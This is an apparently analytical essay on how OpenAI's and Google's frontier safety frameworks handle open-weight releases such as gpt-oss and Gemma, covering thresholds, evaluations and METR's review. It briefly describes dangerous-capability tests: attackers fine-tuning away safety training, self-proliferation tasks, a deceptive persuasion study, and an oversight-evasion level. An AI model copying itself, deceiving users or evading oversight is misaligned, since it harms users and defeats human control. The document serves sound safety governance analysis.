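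A model with High capability also needs security controls, which make a public release look even harder to justify. OpenAI requires strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication and logging, partly to stop people from stealing the weights. These controls would be pointless if anyone could download the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. If OpenAI published the weights of a model at that level, it would give up the only protection it had promised.

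So although OpenAI doesn't explicitly forbid itself from publishing a High model, almost everything depends on whether the model is below the threshold.

Newer policies have changed little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no specific rule for open weights either, though OpenAI says it will choose safeguards in light of a model's "release and distribution strategy". The framework keeps the biology definition of High but calls it Tier 2. OpenAI also argues that it can often deal with harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, better by monitoring models after deployment than by testing them beforehand. That approach suits open models poorly because OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer.

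When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, with no mention of open weights. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version.

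### The argument from o3

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss is below High rests on a comparison with o3, and it can be written as three premises:

1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss shows roughly the most that a realistic attacker could get out of the model.
2. The fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 in the areas that matter.
3. o3 is below High.

If all three claims are true, gpt-oss is below High. The fine-tuning experiments support the first two fairly well, subject to the previous section's reservations about effort and SecureBio's tests, but the claim about o3 is weaker.

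METR, which reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to the High threshold and noted that it had scored above expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find out why a published laboratory protocol failed. METR concluded that this one test seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would designate a model as High.

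OpenAI's verdict on o3 may still be right. If a novice has to solve many practical problems to make a weapon, a model that is bad at fixing failed experiments may not help them enough to succeed, however much it knows about pathogens. Lacking that one skill could then keep a model below the threshold. o3 also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, the debugging test that OpenAI added later, so the weakness was probably real and not specific to one set of questions.

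However, the count of three out of four depends on the expert baseline. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but fell short of the most common answer among experts. METR presumably used the lower baseline. With the higher one, o3 would have exceeded experts on only two tests. A company that doesn't publish its cutoffs can describe the same score as above or below expert level.

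OpenAI's later treatment of GPT-6 Astra is a bigger problem for the argument. Astra scored only about two points above o3 on ProtocolQA and missed the threshold on repairing published protocols, but OpenAI still decided to treat it as High. So although the protocol debugging result had mattered a lot for gpt-oss, a year later, in 2026, OpenAI did not think that failing this kind of test was enough to keep a model below High. This doesn't show that o3 should have been High, because Astra was much stronger in other respects and OpenAI called its decision precautionary.

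Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI has since described this practice in its governance framework, saying it has treated models as above a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to rule out High for gpt-oss, and a borderline result would not have been enough. OpenAI evidently believed that the debugging scores did rule it out.

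Finally, OpenAI could have fixed a mistake about o3, because it still controlled that closed model. It could not reverse the release of gpt-oss, but it used the verdict on o3 to clear it. Even if the verdict was probably right, it deserved more scrutiny when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss.

### METR's review

OpenAI consulted three outside parties about its method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI, they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question its researchers in a one-hour session. METR commented on fine-tuning results from a trial run on o4-mini, before OpenAI ran the revised experiments on gpt-oss.

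METR describes the scope of its review as "intentionally narrow". OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they would help draw out dangerous abilities or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be done within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of these guidelines had also invited suggestions for mitigations. The time limit alone excluded a new laboratory study with human novices, which would have given the most direct evidence of whether gpt-oss could help them. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It was also not asked to consider some better-resourced cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new version.

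METR made 17 recommendations and sent them to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. It classed six as highly urgent:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all models |
| Biology training data closer to ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plots of how scores change with more computing at test time | Published them for one evaluation, by METR's count |
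| Clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources | Defined the assumed attacker in the paper |
| Refusals separated from lack of ability | Published scores for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Clear criteria for High, and a reason for using ProtocolQA | Gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR considers that OpenAI only partially addressed the request for clear criteria and implemented the other five. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table shows eight. The partially addressed request may explain the difference. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

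This work was useful. For example, the request for training data closer to ProtocolQA made the experiment a fairer test of whether an attacker could remove the model's main weakness. Without that data, a low debugging score could have meant only that nobody had tried to raise it.

One urgent recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal, that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test was probably right, since a flawed measure of laboratory troubleshooting is better than none. But keeping it also meant that OpenAI retained one of the two in-house biology tests on which gpt-oss was clearly below experts.

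OpenAI never gave METR a clear answer about what would have counted as High. It first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR acknowledges that this matches the framework, in which OpenAI reserves the right to judge all the evidence together. When METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

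The two answers are compatible. OpenAI could fix a score for each test in advance and then use its judgment if the results were mixed. Some judgment is hard to avoid, because every test measures help to novices only indirectly, and tests can turn out to be flawed, as the early version of ProtocolQA did. But pre-registration is meant to stop people from changing a threshold after they have seen the results, and outsiders can check for that only if they know what the threshold was. As a compromise, METR suggests that a company update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or with reviewers before running the tests. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was partly doing this by publishing indicative thresholds for individual biology tests, though for a closed model that it was treating as High anyway.

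METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit at OpenAI's request. When discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, it had mentioned differences between an earlier draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, but this deletion concerned the point that METR found least satisfactory.

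### Expected deaths and a net benefit

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discussed the release in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He approved of the outside review and thought the choice of experts was reasonable, but he could not tell what the experts thought of the results overall. He thought the tests did not rule out that gpt-oss was High, so he guessed there was about a 25% chance that it was.

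Greenblatt also estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills two million people would give the same figure, though by far the most likely outcome would be no deaths. His estimate counts only deaths that would not have happened without the release, given the other models that exist. He thought the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if all the others were at least as safe.

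Even so, he tentatively supported the release and expected it to reduce deaths over the longer term. The specific benefit he named was to research. He thought Redwood would probably find the model useful, and he expected other organisations in a similar position to do better work because of it. He was reluctant to endorse the release strongly because of the deaths it might cause.

Greenblatt gives no calculation for the 2,000 deaths in this post, so the figure is best read as an informed but rough guess. His reasoning is more useful than the number. OpenAI treats High as a threshold and requires no extra safeguards for a model below it. Greenblatt thinks the model is probably below the threshold, but his expected death toll is still high because he sees a modest chance that he is wrong, and the harm in that case would be very large. OpenAI published no comparable estimate of harm, or of the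 benefits that might outweigh it.

Some readers thought Greenblatt was much too worried. One replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it wasn't very capable and made up facts at an absurd rate. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without web browsing, gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, and an attacker can give gpt-oss a browser.

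### When small steps add up

OpenAI's other reason for the release was marginal risk: on most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss.

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which generally did worse in SecureBio's tests. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss. These models reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. Since its release on 5 August 2025, gpt-oss has been part of the baseline for judging new open models, so the next developer can cite it to argue that its own model adds little risk.

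This is how the small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about can add up. A developer that looks only at marginal risk never has to stop releasing models, as long as each is just slightly better than the last. Greenblatt accepts that the tests are strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but thinks the overall level of risk matters more than marginal risk for avoiding a race to the bottom.

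The marginal argument still has some force. If Kimi K2 can give an attacker nearly the same help, keeping gpt-oss private protects few people, and no company can undo its competitors' releases. OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss was below High, an absolute limit that stops small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely. But the two arguments are not independent. If o3 was really above High, gpt-oss may have been too, and so may the open models that scored about as well. OpenAI would then have only the marginal argument to justify the release.

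The framework's conditions for relaxing safeguards after another developer's release apply to that situation, and they require OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened. OpenAI did not go through these steps for gpt-oss because it had concluded that the model was below the High threshold. Under the framework, the comparison with rival models was therefore extra reassurance and could not have replaced that conclusion.

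The comparison also left out some ways an open model can add risk. It used test scores, which don't account for the fact that more people can run a model that fits on a single graphics processor than a much larger one with the same score. An attacker could also combine models, using an open one to answer the questions that a stronger closed model refuses. One reviewer proposed measuring how much an open model could add in this way. OpenAI declined because closed models mostly don't refuse the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a reasonable objection to the proposed measurement, but it leaves the risk unmeasured.

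OpenAI's safety case depended on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen being nearly as good as gpt-oss. Yet Goldman reports that OpenAI declined to benchmark gpt-oss against those models on reasoning and left that comparison to others.

### What OpenAI has opened since

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that it had fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. They check whether text breaks a written safety policy supplied by a developer, and explain their reasoning. TechInformed reports that they beat both gpt-oss and the reasoning model in GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test of how accurately models apply several policies at once. It doesn't mention any dangerous-capability tests.

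Under the framework, OpenAI would ordinarily not have needed further safety measures for these models, because it had judged their parent model, gpt-oss, below High. This makes sense for a text classifier if the additional training taught it little about biology or hacking. Someone with bad intentions could start from the original gpt-oss anyway. But any mistake in judging gpt-oss, or o3 before it, would also affect the judgment of these models. OpenAI's judgment of the smaller gpt-oss-20b is also an inference, because the company ran its dangerous-capability tests on the larger model.

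By April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also listed a text model called circuit-sparsity with 0.4 billion parameters. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter* describes another small open-weight model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, that finds names, addresses, passwords and other private details in text so developers can remove them. Neither announcement gives a safety argument for publishing the weights. OpenAI probably didn't need one under its own rules, because the framework applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Both models count as below the threshold by default, which is very likely correct given their size.

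There is little evidence that OpenAI has released a larger successor to gpt-oss. The releases it listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 were versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, none described as open-weight. In the introduction to the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the organisation's chief technology officer wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the preceding six weeks. He did not name the lab there, and the description could fit several companies. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that 25 signatories backed an open letter defending open-weight AI in July 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

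## What Google's Frontier Safety Framework says about open weights

Google has a separate rule for open weights, while OpenAI does not. Google can publish the weights of a model that has reached a danger threshold if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" and finds the remaining risk of misuse acceptable. In assessing that remaining risk, it can take into account that rivals already offer similar models with weak safeguards. Neither condition applies to a model that has reached no threshold, and Google doesn't promise to test its less advanced models for dangerous abilities before placing them in that group.

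These rules are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company published on 17 April 2026.

### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. In version 3.1, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover "significant but not severe" harm. The framework has five CCLs and two TCLs.

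| Level | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN, critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
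| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control | None stated |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates (and it has already done so) | 3 |
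| AI research automation, critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, where a higher number means protection against more capable thieves. Google added level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google measures uplift for the misuse levels against a world without generative AI. The thresholds therefore concern absolute risk, as does OpenAI's High threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline.

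An open model that improves gradually would presumably reach the CBRN tracked level before the critical one. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins. Cybersecurity has no tracked level, so a model that could do significant but not severe harm there wouldn't reach any threshold.

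### The full assessment and the lighter check

Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangerous abilities behind each level. Google considers these tests the most direct evidence of whether a model has reached a level.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model crosses this threshold, a later version might reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so Google examines more closely how near the model is and draws up a response plan.

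Google calls the lighter check a "material capability change assessment" and mainly uses it to decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment. Google looks at where the model came from, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. For new versions, Google may add shortened tests for dangerous capabilities.

Google writes that it "may also apply" this check to models that are not on the frontier, to see whether they need the full assessment. It defines frontier models as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses the term for its most powerful models. Google calls the Gemma family "lightweight, open models" on Google DeepMind's *Gemma* product page, so Gemma would normally fall outside the frontier. However, the definition is loose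 enough that a new Gemma model could meet it by matching an older or smaller Google model, while still being far behind the best version of Gemini, Google's closed flagship family.

For a model outside the frontier group, Google can therefore do nothing under the framework, do only the lighter check, or do the lighter check and then the full assessment. The glossary includes the lighter check in the "inherent risk assessment", and Google accepts any model for which that assessment indicates that no level has been reached. Google can therefore treat a model as below the threshold by default, based on its size and general benchmark scores, without testing whether it can help with weapons or hacking.

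This shortcut has a reasonable basis. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Google can therefore learn something about dangerous abilities from general benchmarks, and fully assessing a very small model would probably waste effort. The shortcut is riskier for a model that is unusually good at one dangerous subject for its size. Google also doesn't say what size or score would trigger the full assessment, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the rule consistently.

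### If an open model reaches no level

Suppose Google trains a medium-sized model that it wants to release openly. If the model counts as frontier, Google gives it the full assessment. If not, Google may give it the lighter check. If either one shows that the model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google deems it acceptable for deployment, reasoning that it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

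Google applies the same rule, with the same safety margin, whether it offers a model through an API or publishes the weights, even though it can't correct a mistake after publishing them. A model that has crossed an alert threshold but not the CCL itself also passes. That makes sense for a closed model, because Google controls the next version and can test it, but outsiders can train an open model further, and nobody has to test the result.

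Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, gave a more specific safety margin. Google aimed to test its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and to design the tests to give warning before a model was within three months of a critical capability level (CCL). Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep fine-tuning it for much longer than that.

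Google also stated in 2024 that a model's capabilities included whatever "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning would produce. It dropped that sentence from versions 3.0 and 3.1. Its tests now use "scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" and aim to cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. "Other augmentations" could include malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss, but Google doesn't commit to testing for that. An open model could therefore stay below every capability level in Google's tests and still reach one after an attacker trains it further.

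### If it reaches a misuse level

If the model reaches the critical level for CBRN, Google accepts the release provided it meets one condition about security and one about deployment.

Google can meet the security condition in any of three ways:

- It protects the weights at the recommended level, which here is 2+.
- It judges its security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what other developers do for similar models.
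- It judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Level 2+ may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. None of these measures protects weights that anyone can download, so for an open release Google would need one of the other two routes. The obvious one is the judgment about benefits, but Google could also argue that publishing its model merely matches another developer's security if that developer has already published the weights of a similarly capable model.

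The deployment condition is harder to meet. Google must find that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside the company, which includes publishing weights. For a model at a CCL, Google also needs a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the severe risk enough. A model at the CBRN tracked level must meet the same two conditions but does not need a safety case.

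The safeguards Google suggests include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. Only safety training stays with a downloaded model, and Google writes that releasing weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". All four versions of the framework include this warning, with small changes. Google tells its assessors to consider how likely someone is to get around or disable a safeguard. For an open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests only because of its training, they would have to conclude that someone is very likely to do so.

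The scale of the release also counts against open weights, since Google considers small, private deployments potentially much less risky than large or public ones. Google can keep the release of a closed model small. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it first gave Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

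Google also considers how often people have misused similar models and how much harm resulted. A lack of known incidents is less reassuring for open models, because no provider monitors their use.

### Counting rivals' weak safeguards

The one remaining factor that could clearly favor an open release is other publicly available models. Google can consider how capable they are and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

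Google uses an absolute measure to decide whether a model has reached a misuse level, and can then use a marginal measure to decide whether to release it anyway. If a rival has published a model at the critical CBRN level, Google could publish one at the same level, even though both would add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The objection that small marginal risks add up over many releases also applies here.

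Google's comparison can include closed models. Suppose Google justifies publishing a model's weights by citing a rival's equally capable closed model, whose filters are easy to get past. If the rival repairs its filters a month later, the dangerous ability becomes hard to get from the rival's model but remains available in every copy of Google's. The comparison was accurate at release but no longer holds, and Google has no way to adjust.

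In a more detailed passage, Google gives the example of a rival whose safeguards are less effective than its own, but it does not require its own safeguards to be better. Such a requirement would help restrain an open release, because attackers can remove Google's safety training just as they can remove a rival's. OpenAI's rule for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor is stricter on this point, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor.

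### When the clause appeared

Google added the clause about the benefits of open release to the framework in February 2025 and has since given it a larger role.

| Version | The open-release clause | Comparison with other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Absent | Absent |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | A reason to adjust the recommended security level | Can affect security if similar, widely available models have not demonstrably led to severe risks |
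| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Also one way to meet the security criterion for accepting a model at a CCL | Can affect security if similar public models have weaker security, and can also count in favor of deployment |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Extended to models at a TCL | Nearly the same as in 3.0 |

In version 1.0, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, if a model came close to a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. That version gave no obvious way to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, but it listed how to balance reducing risk with "fostering access and innovation" as a question for later versions.

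In version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), the clause appears in a passage about when the recommended security levels might change. In a post announcing the update the same day, Google DeepMind (2025) argued for protecting weights because access to them "allows removal of most safeguards".

Two changes in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made an open release easier to justify. Google moved the clause into the criteria for accepting a model's risk. It also changed the comparison next to the clause. Google had previously considered whether similar models had demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks, but under version 3.0 it considers whether other developers protect similar models less well. A rival's weaker security could therefore be a reason for Google to lower its own, even if no one had shown that the rival's model was harmless.

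Version 3.1 is slightly stricter in one respect. In 3.0, Google introduced its acceptance criteria with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds, but in 3.1 it shortened this to "if". It also added the sentence about models that are not on the frontier, for which 3.0 had no rule. Google announced its open model family Gemma 4 on 2 April (*Gemma 4*, 2026), fifteen days before version 3.1, so that release came under version 3.0.

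There is no sign of a version later than 3.1. On 23 September, Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) that 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assessed a model against both CCLs and TCLs.

### Exception or loophole?

The clause can be read as a sensible exception. Open models benefit research, privacy and competition, and a framework based only on risks would leave those benefits out. Google's baseline also makes some exception almost necessary. Google compares every model with a world without generative AI, so ordinary open models may eventually pass a threshold even when equally capable ones have been available for years. Without an exception, Google would have to protect the weights of a model that gave attackers nothing new. Google DeepMind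 also said in 2025 that it had chosen its CCLs conservatively and that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm.

On this reading, the clause is also fairly narrow. It removes the requirement to protect the weights from theft, which would be pointless for weights Google intends to give away, but it doesn't remove the deployment condition. Google states separately that an external deployment can go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The benefits are not among the factors Google lists for that decision.

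On a less favorable reading, the clause requires nothing an outsider could check. Google doesn't say which benefits count, or whether its own commercial interests are among them. It sets no standard of evidence and doesn't require anyone outside the company to review the judgment. The clause also covers the AI research levels, including the one at which a model could replace any team improving AI at Google. Google recommends its highest security level for such a model and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic if there is no effective defense. But it could still meet the security condition for that model by judging that openness was worth the risk.

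Both readings fit the text. The first explains well why Google might want the clause, but it depends on Google applying the deployment condition strictly. Few models at a CCL could pass as open releases if assessors take seriously how easily attackers can remove safety training, but many could if assessors give a lot of weight to rivals' unprotected models. The framework allows for "subjective analysis" and for balancing safety with innovation, so its wording doesn't show how strictly Google will apply the condition.

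It is also unclear who would make the judgment. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve Google DeepMind's response when a model reached an alert threshold, but version 3.1 names none. The GovAI reviewer criticises Google for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The staff who assess the risks may also have moved. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in August that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would transfer in September from DeepMind to the public policy and government relations unit. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, or bring them closer to the company's political interests.

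Google publishes long safety reports on its flagships, but the framework doesn't require it to publish its reasons for an open release. Google says only that it aims to inform government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A model released under the clause probably wouldn't meet that description, because Google would already have judged its remaining risk acceptable.

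## What Google tested and published for each generation of Gemma

In 2024, Google published more about the dangerous capabilities of Gemma 2 than it later did about those of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 combined. Its open models became much better at science over these generations. The table shows the score of the largest model in each generation on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from Google's developer site and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4.

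| Generation | GPQA Diamond | Dangerous-capability results that Google published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (February 2024) | Not available | None in the technical report |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 34.3% | Scores for hacking, finding flaws in code, self-proliferation and persuasion; CBRN knowledge "low" |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | 42.4% | CBRN knowledge "low" |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | 84.3% | None |

### Gemma 1 and 2

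When it released the first Gemma models, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning them for malicious purposes and that the release was irreversible. It ran the models through standard benchmarks for problems such as toxic language and social bias, and had staff search for weaknesses. Its main argument for the release was that more capable systems were already accessible, so it expected Gemma to have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk from AI. It said it might test later models more extensively, or release them in stages, as their capabilities grew.

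Google tested Gemma 2 more extensively. *Gemma 2* (2024) compares the results of the 27-billion-parameter model with those of Google's closed Gemini models. In the hacking tests, a model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Gemma 2 solved 34 of 76 fairly easy challenges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Gemma 2 solved one of 13 harder challenges that Google wrote, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved four. Neither model solved any of another 13 challenges based on Hack the Box, a platform for practising hacking.

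Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and obtains the computing power to keep running. Gemma 2 completed none of ten tasks testing this, failing even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. It completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps, compared with 25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one of Google's studies with human participants, the model posed as a learning assistant while secretly trying to get people to click a suspicious link. It persuaded 34% of them, about the same share as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

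Google ran these tests on the instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones, and didn't report trying to make the model more dangerous beforehand. It gave no scores for CBRN. But outsiders could see how far Gemma 2 was from Gemini on most kinds of task, and had scores to compare the next generation with.

### Gemma 3: one test and no scores

Google changed its approach with Gemma 3, adopting the rule of thumb that in-depth tests of a stronger model often provide enough assurance about weaker ones (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). It therefore ran a "streamlined" set of tests and reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk.

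In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) wrote that Google specifically tested whether people could misuse the model to create harmful substances because it was better at science and mathematics than its predecessor. They reported that the results indicated a low level of risk.

The tests used multiple-choice and similar closed questions about facts. Google used an internal question set for biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Macknight and colleagues' method for chemical hazards. It concluded that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas was low, but published no scores, threshold or expert baseline.

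Google had described the CBRN test for Gemma 2 in almost the same words and reported the same result, so Gemma 3's improvement in science doesn't seem to have led to a new kind of test. Google published nothing on hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion for Gemma 3.

A knowledge test like this is better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. As Google explains in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the questions cover information that an attacker needs but that isn't enough on its own, so a model that can't answer them is less likely to enable severe harm. The word "low" could describe a score close to guessing or one a little below an expert's. A score close to guessing would be good evidence that Gemma 3 was below the CBRN threshold, as long as refusals hadn't pulled it down, but a score a little below an expert's would be much weaker evidence.

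### Gemma 4: the same tests as Gemini?

Google released four sizes of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and announced a fifth on 3 June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026). Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models".

The results it reports there cover content safety, or how often a model produces material that Google's policies forbid, such as hate speech, harassment, sexual content or encouragement of suicide. Google saw "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category and "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes, while unjustified refusals stayed low, but it gives no figures. It ran the tests without safety filters, which suits an open model. But a low rate of violations mainly shows that the model's own refusal training works, and attackers can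 remove that training.

The Gemma 4 report has a single sentence on severe risks, in which Google writes that it balances development speed with targeted testing while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework. The Gemma 3 report contained a nearly identical sentence, but there Google also explained why it relied on tests of stronger models and described the CBRN test. Google left out both for Gemma 4.

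The missing results aren't on Google's other main pages about the model either. Google DeepMind's model card gives evaluation results for the same content-safety categories as the technical report. On its Gemma 4 product page, Google writes about "infrastructure security protocols", which protect systems from intruders and have little to do with what a model can help someone do. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier-safety page linked to a full safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but to none for Gemma.

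Google may still have tested Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities and not published the results. It tests Gemini for both policy violations and dangerous capabilities, so a promise of "the same" evaluations could cover both. If the promise covers only content safety, many readers will think it covers more. Google also names no outside tester in the safety section, and no internal body that approved the release.

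The lack of a published CBRN test for Gemma 4 stands out because the models had improved so much. In 2025, Google thought Gemma 3's progress in science was worth a specific test, although its largest model had gained about eight points on GPQA Diamond. The largest Gemma 4 then gained almost 42 points, reducing the share of wrong answers from 58% to 16%.

Part of that gain comes from thinking mode, in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before answering. Google ran Gemma 4 in this mode and Gemma 3 without it, so the gap between their scores reflects more than a difference in knowledge. The largest Gemma 4 would presumably score lower without thinking mode, but 84.3% is the more relevant figure for judging risk because everyone who downloads the model can use that mode. The smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, scored 43.4%, slightly more than the largest Gemma 3. OpenAI's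 gpt-oss-120b had scored 80.1%.

### What Gemini's results imply about Gemma

Google doesn't explain in the Gemma 4 report why it thought the models were below its danger thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), but it probably used the heuristic from Gemma 3. Google tested its stronger Gemini models thoroughly and found that they had not reached any CCL. Gemma 4 is weaker and comes from the same research, so it shouldn't have reached one either.

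Relying on tests of the strongest model can yield better evidence than testing every small model separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes knowledge questions, open-ended questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and tests by outside groups. The company also considered early results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which novices worked on a biological threat scenario with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Nobody is likely to run such a trial for each small open model, but if the strongest model gives novices little help, a clearly weaker one should give them less.

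But the argument works only if the stronger model would be below the threshold without its safeguards. If Gemini is safe only because of filters and monitoring, its safety doesn't carry over to a model that people run on their own computers. The table lists Google's published verdicts for the Gemini models of this period. Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs.

| Model | Verdict published | CBRN | Cybersecurity |
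|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | CCL not reached, but the model could lower barriers for attackers with few resources | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not ruled out | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
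| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |

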